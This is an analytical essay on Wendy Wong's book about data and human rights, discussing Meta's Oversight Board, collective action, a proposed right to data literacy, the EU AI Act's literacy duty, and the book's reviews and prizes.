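In chapter 6, Wong says that technology companies govern. In her summary for the Next Big Idea Club, she defines governing as creating order around shared expectations by setting rules and finding ways to enforce them. Meta does this when it writes the standards for Facebook and Instagram and removes posts that break them. Its services reach more than three billion people, far more than any government governs.

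The head count is slightly misleading, since Meta can delete a post but cannot tax or imprison anyone. Users can also leave, though they give something up. Wong's Canadian example is more persuasive. In 2023 Google and Facebook said they would block news in Canada during a dispute over paying publishers. Google reached an agreement with the government, but Meta went ahead with the block, on which Canadians had no vote. Wong argues that cutting off news affects more than free expression, because people rely on information to exercise other rights, such as the right to education.

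International human rights law has little direct effect on such a decision, because companies are not parties to the treaties. The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie drafted, therefore distinguish states' legal duty to protect people's rights from companies' responsibility to respect them, which means avoiding harm and putting right the harm they do. Wong asks what happens if companies don't meet this responsibility. A company that ignores it breaks no treaty, although it may break a national law.

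Her main case is the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) set up to answer that kind of criticism. The board launched in October 2020. *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future* describes it as nearly two dozen experts from different countries and professions, paid by a Delaware trust and empowered by Meta to decide what stays on its platforms. Users can appeal to the board once they have tried Meta's own process, and Meta can refer hard cases itself. The board checks Meta's decision against the company's rules and values, then against human rights standards on free expression. Under those standards, a limit on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

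The board's best-known decision concerned Donald Trump, whose account Facebook suspended on 7 January 2021, after a mob stormed the US Capitol. Facebook referred the case to the board two weeks later. In May the board upheld the suspension but criticised Facebook for making it indefinite, writing that "Facebook cannot make up the rules as it goes." A penalty with no stated length doesn't meet the requirement for a clear rule.

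In New America's *Meta's Mandate-Free Governance* (2023), the political scientist Swati Srivastava sees the board as part of a larger problem she calls "private polity-making", in which a company governs the public without authority from voters or states. The board's remit is also narrow. For its first seven months, users could appeal only against removals, so they could not ask the board to take down a harmful post that Facebook had left up. By March 2023 it had decided 35 cases, while about 200,000 posts became eligible for appeal every day.

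Both descriptions of the Oversight Board are true. It has real power over individual posts but much less over policy. In its 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the board overruled Meta's choice to leave up a deepfake of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees. Quartz (2026) explains that Meta must respond to the board's policy recommendations but need not adopt them. When Meta changed its fact-checking operations in 2025, the board could only object.

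Even the board's binding decisions depend on Meta's promise to obey them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* stresses that they look like court rulings but technically bind no one, and that the board exists only as long as Meta wants it to. A court can rule against a hostile government because the government usually can't abolish it. The board is still better than leaving every decision to Mark Zuckerberg, because a company does itself some harm when it breaks a public promise, and because the board has made Meta publish reasons it once kept private.

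Al Akbar's criticism of the book also applies to the Oversight Board. He doubts that individual rights can capture collective power, and he worries about whether citizens can still take part in democratic life on platforms that companies control. The board hears individual complaints about single posts, but it gives users no part in choosing its members or writing Meta's rules, so it does not make them stakeholders in Wong's sense.

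The board is also an odd choice for a book about data. Wong introduces the chapter as one about data governance, and she complains elsewhere that the debate about rights and technology rarely goes beyond privacy and free expression. Yet the board deals with what people post, and its stated purpose is free expression. Srivastava notes that users cannot challenge advertising or algorithms there, which are where Meta uses data about people. The case supports the claim that companies govern, but it shows much less about how human rights could limit what they collect.

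Since the book came out, the board's funding has become less secure. Meta committed $130 million when the board launched and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, and in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts for the next two years and told members it might stop paying after 2028. In May 2026 the co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the board's operations through 2028 and would keep referring cases. The additional funding was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*.

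On 20 October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches for removing the content, while critics suspected suppression. The board can criticise Meta, but Meta funds it and decides whether to keep doing so after 2028.

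## The right to data literacy, and how reviewers and prize juries judged the book

Late in the book, Wong proposes a right to data literacy, partly to help people act together. Meta's Oversight Board takes appeals one post at a time, and a user who dislikes Meta's rules can do little about them alone, but billions of users acting together could do a great deal.

### Why so many people find it hard to act together

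The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to get what all their members want. A law that limits data collection, for example, also protects people who did nothing to help pass it. Helping takes time and money, and one more helper makes almost no difference, so most people leave the work to others. Small groups do better because each member has more to gain and the others notice who doesn't help. Wong likewise says that a group usually has to be small enough for its members to feel invested, but nearly everyone has a stake in data.

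Wong counts possible social consequences among the drawbacks of collective action, along with the work of coordinating people from different backgrounds. The Madeups face some of these consequences even though Jason is only defending a popular product. After he blogs about the doorbell quarrel and appears on a couple of local radio shows, a commenter threatens to publish his private details.

Wong describes how data are used to sort people into groups without their knowledge, a difficulty Olson did not have to consider. An advertiser's algorithm may group a woman with thousands of strangers who shop late at night and have recently moved house, and none of them will know the group exists.

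This is an obstacle, but people do not have to organise in the groups that algorithms make. Tenants can organise as tenants. Helen Stokes's class action against a screening company won a settlement for people who did not need to know each other. But Stokes knew that a landlord had turned her down, whereas someone who never sees an advertisement for a flat because software judged her a poor prospect does not know she has anything to complain about.

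Wong says people will take on the early burden of organising if they see a benefit, which may be profit or the success of a cause they believe in. Political scientists call activists who are motivated by a cause "norm entrepreneurs". A norm is a shared expectation about what behaviour is acceptable. It has no legal force, but people can rally around it and governments can later write it into law. Norm entrepreneurs promote an idea until it catches on in a few places and then more widely. Wong credits activists with securing global norms and laws on issues including cluster munitions and the trade in small arms. Corey Madeup suggests how this might work on one street. Claire has taught many of the neighbourhood's children, some of whom are now adults living nearby, so she might persuade other households to switch off their cameras.

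Wong's work on NGOs also taught her that human rights campaigners do best by repeating the same message everywhere, and that they cannot change anything unless they know what they are asking for. The campaigners against land mines wanted a ban, but Wong does not want to ban data collection. It is much simpler to ask for a right to data literacy than to demand that companies respect autonomy, dignity, equality and community.

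### What the right would cover

By data literacy, Wong means understanding how and why collectors make data, what choices shape the data and what effects they have. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that this does not mean teaching people to use a computer or smartphone. A skilled user of a video doorbell can widen the area it films, but a data-literate user would also ask who else can get the footage, how long it is kept and who has to walk past the camera. Wong does not think everyone needs to become a data scientist. In her summary for the Next Big Idea Club, she says community programmes already teach people without technical training why assumptions matter and how the choice of data affects what anyone learns from them.

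The Universal Declaration of Human Rights already includes a right to education, and Wong would expand it to make data literacy as ordinary a part of schooling as reading and arithmetic. She argues that people cannot influence how collectors use data unless they understand what collectors do. She also argues that making and using data has become a core human experience, so people should understand it for their own sake, even if that doesn't lead companies to treat them better.

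If data literacy builds on the existing right to education, campaigners would not have to persuade governments to recognise an entirely new right. But the right to education mainly binds states. Although Wong wants human rights to reach companies, the one right she wants to expand would give new duties to education ministries rather than to companies such as Amazon.

Wong would start with primary and secondary schools, and she names Estonia as the country that has led the way with extensive teaching in data literacy. Her summary gives no results from Estonia, so the example doesn't show whether the teaching works. Changing a curriculum takes years. It also does nothing for adults who have already left school, which Wong does not mention in the summary.

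In the meantime, Wong wants governments to fund libraries as "stewards of data and data literacy". Libraries already help people learn to read, and they reach much of society. The title of chapter 7 contrasts them with Twitter. Unlike Twitter, a public library does not make money by recording what visitors look at. Wong has since made her case to library workers, in a talk advertised in BCLA Connect's *Human Rights and AI* on how public libraries could bring about widespread data literacy. According to Al Akbar, the book also gives civil society organisations a large part in spreading data literacy.

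Wong also wants universities to train data scientists, computer scientists and engineers more broadly, so that they consider how their creations will affect society. This would at least reach people who work for data collectors, but it would not give them much power, because even if an engineer sees that a product will harm people, the employer still decides whether to sell it.

### Whether literacy shifts the burden onto individuals

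Governments can offer lessons as a cheap alternative to protection. Canada's 2026 national AI strategy aims to provide free AI literacy training for all students, according to the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Canada's Strategy for AI Adoption Should Start by Taking Students Seriously*. Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, thinks the strategy includes little about regulation or human rights. Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) summarises her view that the strategy leaves individuals to protect themselves.

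Several cases in Wong's book, and others like them, support this worry. Rafaela Aldaco could have understood tenant screening perfectly and still lost her home, because the landlord's rule allowed no exceptions. Claire Madeup, a teacher who used to be a software developer, is probably the most data-literate person in her house, but her knowledge leads only to an argument about one doorbell. When Pennsylvania's courts made data brokers remove expunged records, tenants benefited without learning anything about databases.

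Khoo objects to literacy without regulation, but Wong wants both. She writes that literacy is only meaningful for individuals within the collectivities they live in, and adds, "We don't stop at data literacy". In a passage that Poon quotes, she complains that thinking about digital literacy has focused too much on individuals and too little on communities, governments and companies. She also told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that governments need better policies, and criticised the United States for asking AI companies, which have a financial stake in the answer, to define AI.

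That answers the charge that Wong would leave people to look after themselves, but it leaves open how much literacy can achieve. Wong calls it "probably the most important, large-scale, long-term solution" for helping people see themselves as data stakeholders. Her account of norms seems to conflict with that claim. The public did not have to learn how land mines work before governments banned them. A few well-informed campaigners did much of the work to get them banned, and everyone else only had to agree that the weapons were wrong.

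The best defence of Wong here is that a photograph of a child who has lost a leg to a land mine needs little explanation, whereas a refusal by screening software looks like ordinary bad luck to anyone who doesn't know how such software works. People may therefore need some data literacy before any campaigner can persuade them that a wrong has occurred. This is a good argument for teaching the basics widely, but a weaker one for putting literacy ahead of regulation, since regulators can act on harms that most voters have never noticed.

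### The literacy duty in the EU AI Act

European Union law has imposed a duty that sounds like Wong's proposal since 2 February 2025. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) explains that Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, "to their best extent", sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems for them.

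The EU has since weakened its AI literacy duty. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy, but nobody has to reach a particular standard. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers made the change because businesses and others had told them that a strict duty did not suit every organisation, and because data suggested that it added to the burden on smaller companies in particular.

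Even the original duty was far from a human right. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the act's definition of AI literacy, which includes knowledge held by "affected persons", meaning people on whom others use AI. But the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, such as contractors. A bank must take steps to train an employee who uses a credit-scoring system, but it has no duty to train the customer. This is closer to Wong's wish for better-trained engineers than to her right to data literacy.

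According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, members voted for the European Commission and national governments to support AI literacy in the wider population. The final Article 4 is narrower and requires them to support the efforts of providers and users of AI systems. The preamble mentions an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools that the Commission and governments could take into account, but it gives pupils no right to be taught.

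### Whether regulating data regulates algorithms

Wong doubts that data literacy is enough on its own, so she turns to regulation and would start with data. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that AI needs computing power, algorithmic innovation and data, and that public debate tends to separate algorithms from the data that power them. She claims that regulating data in effect regulates algorithms. If so, society has less need to hold the "black boxes" themselves to account.

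Her claim holds only if the harm comes from the data, a company cannot do the same thing with other data, and a regulator can find out which data the company used. Clearview AI fits these conditions well, because a ban on scraping photographs would have stopped the company whatever algorithm it used.

Other cases fit badly, such as the match setting on British police software. That setting affects how many innocent people the software flags, but a rule about collecting photographs would not cover it.

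The EU's 2026 amendment offers another test, because it also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers wrote the ban as a rule about systems, not data. Providers may not sell systems meant to make such images, or systems that foreseeably make them if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Possible precautions include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. This approach makes sense because a system could learn how bodies look from lawful pictures and then turn a stranger's holiday photo into a nude image.

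Wong could answer that the holiday photo is also data about a person, and that she asked for limits on how people use data as well as how they collect it. On that reading, her claim withstands the objection but is much less distinctive. Nearly everything an algorithm does to a person uses data about that person, so a rule about "use" would have to cover match settings, safeguards and outputs, which is what people usually mean by regulating algorithms.

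### The reviews

Penguin Random House's page for Wong's book quotes several favourable reviews. The *Science* review calls the book "a timely and engaging exploration" and welcomes its invitation for each person to take part in decisions about data. The *Journal of Democracy* describes it as "a necessary first step toward data literacy and advocacy", and the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* calls it "absolutely fascinating". Because these excerpts help to sell the book, they are poor evidence of what the reviewers thought was wrong with it.

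The same page quotes Poon's 2024 review in the *British Columbia Review*. Poon called the book accessible, persuasive and a pleasure to read, but in a remark the excerpt omits, also called widespread data literacy "an admittedly lofty goal" because people's attention spans are so short. This is a fair objection to a plan that relies on busy adults going to the library to learn about databases. Poon agrees with Wong that opting out is no answer, since even a restaurant menu may now be a code to scan with a phone, and few people can afford to retreat to a cabin with a typewriter.

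The most critical review is Al Akbar's, which appeared in an Indonesian journal of government studies in 2026. He praises Wong for putting people back at the centre of a debate that usually concerns technology, but objects that she treats the language of human rights as adequate. He draws on critics of liberalism to argue that individual rights often fail to capture the collective and structural side of digital power. For example, a company could respect each user's rights and still decide what a whole country reads.

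He develops this with an idea from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished the "system" of administration and markets from the "lifeworld", where people form identities and ties by talking to one another. Habermas thought modern societies go wrong when the system's logic takes over the lifeworld. Al Akbar sees datafication doing this to citizens, as states and companies increasingly treat them as profiles and scores, and less as people who argue and decide things together. He suspects that the greatest danger is the erosion of democratic citizenship, followed by the loss of privacy.

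The objection is partly unfair to Wong. She insists that data are collective, and she told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the book tries to resist the feeling that "we're in this alone". Al Akbar acknowledges that she stresses community and governance. He also thinks her idea of the data stakeholder is more radical than it first appears, because it defends people's ability to act politically.

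Human rights are also less individualistic than Al Akbar suggests. The Universal Declaration protects peaceful assembly, trade unions and the right to take part in government, none of which is much use to a person alone. But he has a point, because the right to take part in government concerns the government of one's country. Wong says that companies like Meta govern too, but nobody has a right to vote on Meta's rules, and teaching people how Meta uses data would not give them one. Al Akbar does not say what institution would give them that right. He only calls for people to defend the spaces where they can speak and participate as citizens.

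### The prizes

The book was shortlisted for the 2024 Lionel Gelber Prize, which the University of Toronto's Munk School runs for non-fiction on international affairs. The prize's page on the book describes it as a "rallying call" for extending human rights beyond people's physical selves. According to UBC Okanagan News' *UBCO professor's book wins Balsillie Prize for Public Policy* (2024), the Canadian diplomat Lionel Gelber founded the Gelber Prize in 1989 to deepen public debate on significant international issues.

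On 26 November 2024 Wong won the $60,000 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy. The Writers' Trust of Canada runs the prize and presented it at a private dinner in Toronto. Thompson (2024), in *'We, the Data' book on mass surveillance wins Balsillie Prize*, lists the other finalists, who received $5,000 each: Gregor Craigie for a book on Canada's housing crisis, Christopher Pollon for one on mining, and M.G. Vassanji for one on identity and belonging. The jurors, Samantha Nutt, Taki Sarantakis and Scott Young, chose the shortlist from 58 titles submitted by 36 publishers.

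According to Writers' Trust of Canada's *Balsillie Prize for Public Policy*, the award goes to non-fiction that advances and influences policy debates relevant to Canadians, with a preference for bold books that bring such issues to general readers. These criteria suit Wong's book, which she calls "agenda setting". They also mean that the jurors were not checking whether co-creation rules out ownership, or whether the four values can decide a hard case.

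In their citation, the jurors called the book "eye-opening" and "gripping". They said that people must understand who collects data, how and why before they can grapple with the legal protections Canadians need, which is close to Wong's practical argument for data literacy. The jurors wrote of protecting "citizens' human rights", although Wong prefers "stakeholder" to "citizen". They also credited the book with showing how to fix the problem "before it is too late", but Wong promises less and warns that human rights are no silver bullet.
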